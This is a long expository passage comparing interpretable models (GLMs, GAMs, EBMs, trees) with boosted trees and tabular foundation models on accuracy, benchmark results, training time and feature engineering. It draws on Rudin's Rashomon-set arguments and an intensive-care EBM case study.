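Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable, though many researchers have assumed so. Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the "Occam dilemma". Rudin criticises a widely copied diagram from the American defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

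She claims that the difference between complex and simple models is often insignificant for structured data with naturally meaningful features, after preprocessing. The claim applies when analysts interpret a model, correct the data and fit again, instead of running every algorithm once on a fixed table.

Rudin's main example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included free-text trouble tickets and records of cables from the 19th century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in predictive performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had constructed along the way.

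The example supports the claim about process, but it also shows how much the conditions matter. Analysts bring a simple model's form closer to the truth by constructing meaningful features, and we would already expect from the theory that a simple model will then do well. Someone who runs a plain logistic regression on raw columns has no such assurance.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrows the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend. This excludes problems such as image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and very complex neural networks dominate. Rudin also limits "simple" models to GAMs, optimised trees and carefully optimised scorecards. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because he had in mind only linear models and CART trees.

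In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, a critic of Breiman who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported results like Rudin's. All his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. Special adjustments for groups of customers did not improve performance, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac was an exception, but Rudin regards it as the norm. Which of them is right depends on what real datasets are like, so arguments about rates can't settle it.

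### Many good models, so perhaps a simple one

Rudin and her colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. It starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $F$ whose training error $\hat L$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

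$$\{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. Breiman warned that two statisticians could fit the same data equally well and draw opposite conclusions about the world. Rudin uses the same effect to argue for simple models, because if a great many models are good, at least one of them is probably simple.

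In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) first use a lottery to illustrate how a set of simple models can include a good one. In their example, 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. A sample of 526 simple models then has a better than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 for the same chance. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

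A second theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its error. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as non-overlapping balls of a certain size that fit inside it, because each ball contains at least one simple model. A larger set therefore contains more of them.

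The result depends mostly on the first condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a simple model lies near every good complex one, then one lies near the best, so the approximation error is small. The condition fails when defaults follow an exclusive-or pattern. A flexible class could contain millions of slightly different neural networks that all predict the defaults almost perfectly, but none of them would be near an additive model. Having many good models doesn't make a good simple one more likely if they all share a pattern that the simple class cannot express.

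The condition is also hard to meet for models small enough to read, since trees need many leaves to follow smooth relations. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a result that when constant pieces on a fixed grid approximate a smooth function, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ pieces and $d$ features. With ten features, halving the error bound takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many pieces. A tree can place its pieces better than a fixed grid does, but a five-leaf tree is not guaranteed to be close to every good complex model.

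Semenova, Rudin and Parr also acknowledge that analysts cannot check in advance whether a simple model belongs to the set of models that are good on new data, as opposed to the training data, because this depends on a distribution that nobody observes. They suggest comparing several very different algorithms as an indirect test. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

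They also fitted model classes of increasing complexity to 52 public datasets, using deeper trees for classification and higher-degree polynomials for regression. In all 52, the training error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. That is encouraging for simple models, though a model could still be too complex to read by the time the error levels off.

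### What noise adds to the argument

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large. They propose a chain of four steps:

1. Random outcomes increase the variance of a model's measured error.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance.
3. Analysts notice the gap in cross-validation and choose a simpler class of models.
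4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one, so an even simpler good model may exist.

Noise in the outcomes makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model misclassifies 5% of borrowers and another 10%. If someone then flips 20% of the outcomes at random, the error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. On 1,000 test rows, the standard error of the first model's rate also almost doubles, from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

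The experiments fit this account. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues added noise to real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. In 12 datasets, the average number of near-optimal trees grew as they flipped more of the outcomes, up to a quarter. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was larger for shallower trees and for linear models with fewer features. The researchers proved some of the steps under stated assumptions, but acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

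The Rashomon ratio in the fourth step compares each model only with the best in its own class, so a class in which every model is equally bad has a ratio of 1. A high ratio among small trees therefore doesn't show that any of them predicts as well as a random forest. That evidence comes only from the third step, where the analyst tests the simpler class on held-out data and finds that it does at least as well.

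Noise also doesn't change approximation error. Flipping 20% of the outcomes in the exclusive-or example lowers the AUC of the model with the product term from 1 to 0.8, but the AUC of every additive score stays at 0.5. Noise raises estimation error, most of all for flexible models. It therefore favours a simple model whose form is roughly right, until the dataset is large enough to average the noise away.

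### A good simple model can be hard to find

Even when accurate simple models exist, Rudin concedes that they "may be hard to find" through optimisation. Choosing the best features, whole-number scores or small trees is NP-hard in general. One of her medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand, looking for a good scoring system.

Better algorithms have eased this problem considerably, and Rudin reports that software can now find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. A large Rashomon set also helps, because the search needs to find only one of its simple members. But these programs search only among the features they are given. If the useful feature is the ratio of debt to income and the table lists only debt and income separately, the best small tree on those columns may predict poorly.

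A large Rashomon set is another reason not to treat the chosen model as an explanation of why people default. Rudin recommends separate methods for causal questions.

### Models that are nearly right

No real specification is exactly correct. Default risk is not precisely additive in any list of features, and no curve in a lender's model has exactly the true shape. Even so, Mourtada showed that, under mild conditions on the data, least squares approaches the best linear predictor at about the same rate, $\sigma^2 p/n$, whether or not the truth is linear. Stone described an additive fit as estimating the closest additive approximation to the truth. A wrong form therefore adds a fixed approximation error to the usual estimation error.

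Suppose the lender's additive model has an approximation error of 0.02, and the general smooth method has none. With ten features and the same illustrative constants as before, their excess errors are:

| Rows | Additive model, slightly wrong | General smooth method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

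The slightly wrong model predicts better until the lender has about 860,000 rows. After that, more data helps only the flexible method. The flexible method would overtake with fewer rows if the simple model's approximation error were larger, or if the flexible method adapted to structure in the data. Real comparisons show some sign of this pattern. Doohan and colleagues found no consistent winner between GAMs and neural networks, but the networks tended to do better on larger datasets.

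An analyst can check for approximation error indirectly, by fitting a flexible model to the same training data and comparing the two models on held-out rows. Rudin recommends using black boxes as a baseline in this way. If boosted trees clearly beat the GAM, the GAM probably lacks an interaction or has a badly shaped curve. A tie is weaker evidence, because both models may lack the same important feature, or the dataset may be too small for the flexible model to do better.

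## How do white-box models compare with black boxes on real data?

White-box models can predict as well as black boxes when their form suits the data. We can't work out from theory how often that happens, so researchers have compared many models on many real datasets. Additive models with pairwise interaction terms usually come fairly close to boosted trees, while plain linear models on raw columns fall well behind. The newest neural networks for tabular data beat all of these on most benchmark datasets.

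### Reviews of published comparisons

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is an influential early review of 71 clinical studies with a median sample of 1,250 patients. The researchers found 282 comparisons between logistic regression and a machine-learning method, and judged the risk of bias in each. A comparison is biased if, for instance, the analyst tunes one of the models on the test data.

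In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two approaches had the same AUC on average, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way at an AUC of 0.75. Machine learning was ahead only in the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, by the equivalent of 0.81 against 0.75, and the design of those comparisons could have produced that advantage. The review is less informative about today's black boxes, because its most common machine-learning methods were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and single classification trees, which are themselves white boxes.

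Doohan and colleagues reviewed studies that compared GAMs with neural networks. They screened 444 papers and kept 143, which together compared the two on 430 datasets using held-out data. The original researchers judged the networks better on 27% of the datasets, the GAMs better on 19% and the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in a third model.

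Doohan and colleagues compared the reported errors directly and found no consistent advantage for GAMs or neural networks. In the AUC results, dataset size mattered only in older studies. GAMs did better on datasets of up to 350 rows in studies before 2017, and neural networks did slightly better on datasets of 2,800 rows or more until about 2015. Neural networks also tended to gain from more predictors, but this advantage shrank over time too.

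Most of these networks were small. The median dataset had 1,400 rows, and the median number of predictors was seven. Papers gave enough detail to work out the network's size for only 35% of the datasets, and the median among those was 21 parameters, not counting the input layer. Seven GAM curves with three effective degrees of freedom each would be about as flexible. The review provides good evidence that GAMs can match the networks applied researchers typically used, but little evidence about large, carefully tuned ones.

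The results also depended heavily on which paper they came from. After allowing for the recorded characteristics of the data and models, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation was between papers, depending on the measure of error. Datasets in the same paper often resemble each other, which may explain some of this. Differences in preprocessing and tuning probably explain some of it too, but most papers didn't describe them in enough detail to check.

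### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

For a long time, the strongest black boxes for tabular data were boosted trees, mainly from the packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on twenty datasets, ten for classification and ten for regression. Two of the common models, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, were white boxes. The other five were random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two kinds of neural network. The search for good settings involved 68,500 model fits, or about 245 for each model on each dataset.

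The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes, and Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Black boxes therefore do not always perform better. They may still do so more often than not, but twenty datasets are too few to establish how often.

The comparison also left out tabular foundation models, which now lead the main benchmarks. TabPFN and TabICL are two well-known families. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how developers build a model of this kind:

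1. Generate artificial tables. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each variable as a random function of its causes, and picks some variables as features and one as the outcome.
2. Train a transformer to predict hidden outcomes in each table from the rows whose outcomes it receives. The first stage of training alone uses about 32 million tables.
3. To make predictions for a real table, give the finished network the labelled rows and the new rows together. It predicts the missing outcomes without any further training.

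The network therefore starts with information about what relations in tables tend to look like, and the slow convergence rates for general smooth functions are derived without that information.

*Position* (2026) describes the design of TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark that includes EBMs, boosted trees and foundation models. It has 51 hand-picked datasets, of which 30 have a yes-or-no outcome, eight have more than two classes and 13 have a numerical outcome. Nested cross-validation chooses a model's settings on one part of the data and tests the result on another. TabArena scores models by AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, log loss (half the average deviance per case) for more than two classes, and root mean squared error for numerical outcomes.

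The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should have the lower error in a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. The default random forest's rating is fixed at 1,000. The table shows some of the 99 entries that Cheng and colleagues list from the end of October 2026. The foundation models ran with default settings, and each of the others is an ensemble of several tuned versions. The last column shows how far the best model's error on each dataset was below the listed model's error, on average.

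| Model | Type | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Shortfall from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1,561 | 1,571 | 1,688 | 12.5% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
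| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| EBM | additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on 98%. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so the last column is a better guide to what a user would lose. Suppose the lender's EBM had an AUC of 0.80. Average gaps of this size would put a linear model at about 0.76, LightGBM at about 0.81 and LimiX-2 at about 0.84. The EBM closes roughly four fifths of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM. These are averages, and the differences on a particular dataset could be much larger or reversed.

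LightGBM, which uses boosted trees, leads the EBM by 114 rating points in classification and by 365 in regression. However, there are only 13 regression datasets, and the interval around the EBM's regression rating extends 190 points below it. Linear regression loses to nearly every other entry on these datasets.

The gap between the EBM and the leading models has widened quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, a tuned neural network led the EBM by 277 rating points. By October 2026 the top model's lead was 703 points. Ratings depend partly on which other models are in the pool, but most of this change reflects better black boxes. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that a newer version of LimiX-2 took first place in November.

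XGBoost sometimes outperforms tabular foundation models. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares it with one such model, TabICL, on eight clinical datasets. XGBoost had the higher AUC on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.800, and 0.792 against 0.771). TabICL did better on datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but by less than the variation between repeated tests.

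Another benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets and includes tests on later time periods and on new groups of cases. It does not include an EBM. In classification, the tuned linear ensemble had a rating of 949, close to the tuned random forests' 962, while the best foundation model reached 1,405. In regression, the linear ensemble was again far behind, at 793 against 1,497. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind BeyondArena, discloses that some of its authors developed versions of TabPFN or work for Prior Labs, a company that builds tabular foundation models.

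A third benchmark, TALENT, is more favourable to additive models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new spline-based GA2M on TALENT's 300 datasets. Without any tuning, the model ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification. They describe this as the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it. The model also includes a term for every pair of features, so although it has the form of a white box, on a wide table it has far too many heat maps for anyone to read.

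### Differences among white-box models

The lender may already have decided to use a white box and want to know which kind predicts best. Billa and colleagues compared nine white-box regression methods on 137 datasets and seven white-box classification methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They included no black boxes, so their results can't show what a user gives up by choosing a white box.

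In regression, EBMs had the best average rank. The next group contained symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN (a neural additive model), and the lasso with squares and products of the features added. The last group contained single decision trees, plain linear models, the ordinary lasso and k-nearest neighbours. However, the difference in $R^2$ scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

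The lasso results show how much a model's inputs matter. The ordinary lasso was in the bottom group, but it moved up a group when software added squares and products of the inputs. The fitting method was the same and the model was still a weighted sum, though its many extra terms made it harder to read.

In classification, the methods could hardly be ranked. EBMs had a slight advantage, a simple probability model called naive Bayes did badly, and the results of the other five methods overlapped. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. F1 uses only yes-or-no predictions, so methods with similar scores could still differ in their predicted probabilities. Billa and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities,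 and again found no ranking.

They also tried to predict from a dataset's properties which method would do better on it. This worked fairly well for regression, where the useful properties included how closely a single feature tracked the outcome and how far the relation departed from a straight line. For classification, the predictions were mostly no better than guessing the average difference, so someone building a yes-or-no model, such as the lender, has to try several methods and compare them on held-out data.

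The October TabArena leaderboard has no entry for single trees, but combining these results gives some idea of how they compare. Trees predicted worse than EBMs in Billa and colleagues' regression tests, and EBMs predict worse than boosted trees on TabArena. Replacing boosted trees with a readable tree therefore probably loses more accuracy than replacing them with an EBM, at least in regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, the evidence is too mixed to say.

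### Predicting for unfamiliar cases

Benchmarks usually draw the test rows at random from the same data as the training rows, but in use a model may have to predict cases unlike any in its training data. Billa and colleagues tested models on such cases by withholding a quarter of the range of outcomes from training, for example all the highest values. On regression tasks, EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking. Decision trees and the lasso with squared and product terms fell, while the ordinary lasso held up better.

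Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their GA2M with LightGBM on a different kind of shift. They removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained the models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed region. A search program chose the regions where a simpler model's predictions were worst.

Additive models should cope with such gaps. Suppose the lender has no past borrowers who combine 45% debt with a six-year-old account, but many with 45% debt and many with six-year-old accounts. An additive model can estimate both contributions and add them, whereas a boosted model that splits on both features has to reuse its predictions for neighbouring combinations.

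On 22 regression datasets, $R^2$ fell by an average of 0.25 less for the GA2M than for LightGBM (95% interval 0.05 to 0.49). The GA2M had the smaller fall on 18 of them. The median advantage of 0.12 is more typical than the average, because two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage.

The average result also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 40 and excluded those on which both models had an $R^2$ below zero in the unfamiliar region, since both had failed there. A dataset on laptop prices met this condition but was kept, and it contributed the largest difference in the GA2M's favour. Without it, the GA2M's average advantage would be 0.16. On two of the excluded datasets, the GA2M failed far more badly than LightGBM, with $R^2$ values of −111 and −232 against −5.7 and −5.5. Including them would reverse the average result.

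A spline can produce extreme values where there are no training data, while a tree predicts a constant based on nearby cases. The evidence therefore suggests that this GA2M usually loses less accuracy than LightGBM in unfamiliar regions, but occasionally makes much larger errors. A user would need to check each curve against the range of the training data.

### Interactions, large samples and raw signals

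White-box models are most clearly worse than black boxes when the outcome depends on many features acting together. The kin8nm dataset in the GA2M comparison comes from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, and the task is to predict how far the end of the arm is from a target. The effect of bending one joint depends on the angles of the others, so a sum of curves and pair terms can't represent the relation. On ordinary test data, the GA2M had an $R^2$ of 0.61 and LightGBM 0.82. But the GA2M scored higher than LightGBM on 15 of the 22 datasets.

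Adding higher-order terms is not a practical remedy because the number of possible interaction terms grows very quickly, as Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*. Fifty features form 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four.

Large samples can also favour black boxes, because extra rows don't reduce approximation error. Billa and colleagues found a similar pattern with symbolic regression, which did very well on small datasets but relatively worse on larger ones. Longer searches didn't help. The researchers suspect that the method's bias towards short formulas kept it from fitting finer patterns detectable with more data.

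How common this is among very large tables remains unclear. TabArena has only two datasets with more than 100,000 rows, and BeyondArena, which has 27, doesn't include EBMs. Black boxes don't always win on large samples, though. In the hospital readmission study, a GA2M trained on nearly 200,000 patients matched boosted trees.

Images, text and raw signals are the hardest data for white-box models. Seet and colleagues explain that the columns of a table can be reordered without losing information, whereas the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence get much of their meaning from their neighbours. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and almost 50 million pairs of features. If a cat in a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, the brightness of nearly every pixel around it changes. A GAM has a separate curve for each pixel, so it cannot recognise the same shape in a new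 position.

Trees have a similar limitation, because each test uses only one feature. According to Seet and colleagues, this is why even boosted trees don't outperform neural networks on image recognition or language, although they generally do better than ordinary deep networks on tabular data. Neural networks, by contrast, can construct features such as edges and shapes.

A white-box model can still help with images and signals if someone turns them into meaningful columns first. The seizure score 2HELPS2B, for example, adds up points for patterns that experts identify in brain-wave recordings. The score is easy to read because people have already done the difficult part of recognising the patterns.

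### Training time

Readable models can be slow to fit. The table gives the training times per 1,000 rows reported in *TabArena*, measured in 2025. Tuning repeats the fit with many settings.

| Model | Seconds, default settings | Seconds, with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1.5 | 47 |
| EBM | 4.7 | 1,332 |
| LightGBM | – | 417 |
| XGBoost | – | 693 |
| CatBoost | – | 1,658 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | – | 6,565 |

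Tuning an EBM took about three times as long as tuning LightGBM. Tuning and ensembling together raised the EBM's rating modestly, from 1,202 to 1,292, and took about 285 times as much computing. An analyst who wants a quick first model can reasonably start with the default settings. The tuned EBM predicts very quickly, taking 0.02 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 0.33 for LightGBM.

Billa and colleagues found that the slowest methods were those that search for especially compact or smooth models. GOSDT, which looks for the best small tree, took about a hundred times as long as the usual greedy method. Its trees were much smaller but predicted slightly worse. IGANN took the longest of all the methods with a recorded training time, but each job had only one CPU core, and IGANN would have benefited from a graphics processor. Symbolic regression ran until its time limit.

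The developers of a foundation model do most of the computing work. They train the model once, which took between about 2,700 and 3,500 hours of graphics-processor time for TabAbax, and users then need no tuning or training for a new table. Prediction still takes computing work because the network has to process the labelled rows as well as the new ones. In TabAbax, this work grows with the square of the number of rows.

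None of these figures includes the time people spend preparing the data or checking the fitted model. For a dataset of ordinary size, even the slow white-box models take only minutes or hours to fit, so computing is unlikely to be the main expense.

### Tuning and features

A comparison can favour one side if its models are tuned more carefully. Most papers in the GAM review didn't report how the researchers tuned their models, so readers can't check whether the comparisons were fair. The recent benchmarks are better. Billa and colleagues allowed every method up to 50 tuning trials within the same time limit, although slow methods may have completed fewer. TabArena tunes EBMs and linear models as well as boosted trees. The leading foundation models won with default settings, so unequal tuning can't explain their lead. In the TALENT comparison, however, the GA2M wasn't tuned.

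Other features of the benchmarks help both sides in ways that are harder to measure. Developers of foundation models repeatedly report results on the same public datasets, and may keep design changes that happen to improve those results. The highest EBM rating belongs to an ensemble. If the software averages the predicted probabilities of several EBMs, the result is no longer a single set of curves that add up on the log-odds scale. The tuned EBM without ensembling was rated 34 points lower in October 2026. The leaderboard also doesn't require an EBM to be short enough to read, and a version with ten curves might predict worse.

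The more serious imbalance comes from the lack of feature engineering. *TabPrep* (2026) observes that recent tabular benchmarks include no baseline with it, and calls the resulting underestimate of achievable performance the "feature engineering gap". Models get the columns as they are, apart from routine steps such as encoding categories. Boosted trees and foundation models can find curves and interactions in those columns by themselves, but a linear model can't, so testing it on raw columns removes the main way a skilled analyst would improve it. The pneumonia study had a milder version of this problem, since its logistic regression received coarser inputs than its GA2M.

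Rudin's claim that simple models rarely lose much accuracy depends on analysts constructing meaningful features and revising them after reading the model. The large benchmarks don't include that work, so they don't test her claim. They compare models fitted to a fixed table, as many users will fit them, and in that setting an EBM is usually a much safer choice than a plain linear model.

Better features wouldn't necessarily close the gap between white-box models and black boxes, because they can help black boxes too. *TabPrep* added automatically generated features to the TabArena tests and raised the best performance on the whole benchmark. A fair test of Rudin's claim would give both kinds of model the same constructed features and the same amount of expert time on many datasets, but none of these benchmarks or reviews does that.

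## How much feature engineering and expertise do white-box models need?

Large benchmarks give every model the same raw columns, but in most real projects someone first decides what the columns should be. A GLM requires the most feature engineering, because it can only weight the features it receives and add them up. GAMs and decision trees can learn curves, cut-off points and some interactions from the data. No white-box model can determine what a missing value means or how best to summarise three days of blood-pressure readings. Most black boxes for tabular data also require someone to make these decisions, so only part of the effort comes from choosing a white box.

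### What a GLM leaves to the analyst

*From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature that a GLM cannot construct. An insurer knows that claims are more frequent near an area of extreme weather, so it adds the coordinates of that area and of each insured location to the data. One location, in Metairie, Louisiana, is 9 km from the area, and another, in Sacramento, California, is 3,000 km away. Distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so the GLM cannot account for it until an analyst computes it and adds it as a column.

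A column that is already in the table may still have the wrong shape. Chalk and colleagues model how often aircraft of different ages have accidents. The frequency falls steeply at first, then more slowly, and then almost levels off, so neither age nor its logarithm gives a straight line. The analyst has several ways to describe such a curve to a GLM:

- **Bins.** With cut points at 5, 15 and 30 years, the model predicts accident frequencies of 0.0078, 0.0039, 0.0022 and 0.0012 for the four age groups. Bins ignore differences within each group and create jumps between groups, and each one adds a parameter.
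- **Polynomials.** The analyst adds the square or cube of age. These curves can behave erratically at the edges of the data.
- **Hinge functions.** A hinge is zero up to a chosen age, called a knot, and then rises in a straight line, so it lets the slope change at the knot.

With knots at 4 and 28 years, the fitted model is

$$\ln(\text{frequency}) = -4.56 - 0.160\,\text{age} + 0.101\max(0, \text{age}-4) + 0.034\max(0, \text{age}-28)$$

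The predicted frequency falls by about 15% a year up to age 4, by 6% a year up to age 28 and by 2.5% a year after that. These three features follow the data closely, but Chalk and colleagues chose the knots after looking at the data. They warn that doing this for every numerical feature takes a lot of time, and that an analyst may mistake noise for a pattern. Software can choose the knots instead, but some choices depend on what the model is for. Suppose the last cut point for yearly mileage is 10,000 miles and a few customers drive 100,000. With bins, they would pay the same as someone who drives 10,000, while an upward-sloping hinge could make their premiums enormous.

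Analysts also need judgement to handle categories with few cases. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (2021), a manual for actuaries, describes a model of claim sizes whose only feature is territory. One of the five territories has just eight claims. The GLM predicts the average of those eight claims for everyone there, whatever distribution and link function the analyst chooses. An actuary working by hand would move the figure towards the statewide average. The GLM gives this estimate a large standard error but doesn't adjust it, so the analyst has to merge the territory with another or use a method that shrinks such estimates towards the average.

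The modeller must also decide how to handle missing and impossible values. Deleting the affected rows may leave too little data, and it can hide a pattern. For example, an office that consistently miscodes its policies may also be worse at assessing risks. The manual's preferred solution is to replace these values with the feature's average or most common value and add a column that flags the error. Another is to fit a second model that predicts the missing value from the other features.

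The analyst has to reduce repeated measurements to single numbers. The lender's column "late payments in two years", for example, summarises 24 monthly records. It counts a late payment from last month the same as one from two years ago, and a GLM can't recover the difference. The analyst could instead use the time since the last late payment, the longest run of late payments or the trend.

Finally, the analyst has to propose the interactions. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. At one minute each, the pairs would take 17 hours to check and the triples would take 253 hours. An analyst who works by hand tests the few combinations they suspect from experience, and misses any interactions that nobody expected.

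### Which decisions GAMs and trees take over

| Decision | GLM | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a feature's effect | analyst | software | software |
| Interactions | analyst | analyst for most spline GAMs, software for a GA2M | software |
| Which features to keep | analyst or lasso | analyst, with help from penalties or rankings | software |
| Grouping of categories | analyst | mostly analyst | software, with difficulty when there are many |
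| Missing values | analyst | analyst, or a separate bin in an EBM | analyst, or built-in rules in some programs |
| Distances, ratios and summaries over time | analyst | analyst | analyst |

Automated decisions can still give poor results. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning*, gave a single tree the latitude and longitude of Belgian policyholders. The tree divided the map into rectangles, which they considered too crude for classifying regions by risk. They also note that a tree can split $q$ categories into two groups in $2^{q-1}-1$ ways. Twenty car makes allow 524,287 splits and forty allow about 550 billion, so programs rely on shortcuts, or the analyst groups the categories first.

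GAMs even require a decision that trees don't, which is whether to cap a variable before fitting. In one of Henckaerts and colleagues' tests, the oldest car was 32 years old in the training data and 37 in the test data. The GAM extended its curve for car age beyond the training data and made huge errors in predicting claim sizes. The analyst can prevent this by capping car age before fitting.

### An intensive-care model and the people who checked it

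A project at the University Hospital Münster in Germany, published in 2022, shows how much work can come before and after the fitting of a white-box model. The team wanted to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. They had data on 15,589 intensive-care stays between 2006 and 2019, and 5.7% of these ended in readmission or death within the three days. The team built an EBM as follows:

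1. The hospital's records contained 6,496 kinds of entry, with about 651 million time-stamped recordings. The team removed entries that nobody had collected during the period, free-text notes, and clinically irrelevant items such as billing information. This left 1,362.
2. A senior physician who knew the records well helped to cut these down further. The team merged 210 of the variables into 50, for instance, and sorted the drugs into 49 categories. They ended up with 169 variables.
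3. EBMs cannot take a series of measurements as input. For each repeatedly measured variable, the team therefore computed the median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over three periods before discharge, which gave 15 features. The periods were 4, 12 and 24 hours for the most frequent measurements, and one, three and seven days for the rarest. Drugs and procedures had simpler summaries. The total was 1,423 features.
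4. Software selected the 80 most useful single-feature curves and then added five pair terms. The team had set a limit of 100 terms so that people could check them all in a reasonable time.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected the 85 terms together. They had agreed beforehand on four reasons for concern: a term might reproduce unfair differences in care, reflect an artefact of the records, contradict medical knowledge or be impossible to interpret. They found no terms that reproduced unfair differences in care, but 33 had at least one of the other problems. They removed the 18 whose problems were clear and affected many patients, and kept the other 15. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per term.

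All five pair terms were among those removed. The physicians could see what the heat maps contained but couldn't work out what the unfamiliar combinations meant clinically. Five of the other removed terms described a blood-clotting test. Plots of the data showed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so curves fitted to earlier patients no longer applied.

The team's main measure of accuracy was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who are positive cases, averaged over different alarm thresholds. Random guessing scores about 0.06, the overall rate of positive cases.

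| Model | Inputs | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM with every curve | 1,423 features | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| EBM with 80 curves | 80 features | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| EBM with 80 curves and five pair terms | 80 features | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| EBM after inspection | 67 features | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Gradient boosting | 1,423 features | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Logistic regression | 130 features | 0.587 | 0.092 |
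| Recurrent neural network | series of measurements | 0.594 | 0.095 |
| SAPS II, an existing severity score | standard items | 0.607 | 0.084 |

The final EBM scored slightly below gradient boosting on the main measure and slightly above it on AUC, but both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated fits. When the team retrained the two models on records from an American hospital, boosting had a slightly higher AUC (0.772 against 0.760). Neither model was very accurate in Münster. At a threshold that detects half of the positive cases, only about one in nine of the EBM's alarms would be correct.

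Gradient boosting received the same 1,423 constructed features, so the long preparation was not specific to the white-box model. The recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, took the measurements as a series and could have made the summaries unnecessary. It did much worse, although 891 positive cases are few for training such a network. The logistic regression also used the constructed features but could give each one only a single weight. Its low AUC suggests that the automatically fitted curves helped even after the feature engineering.

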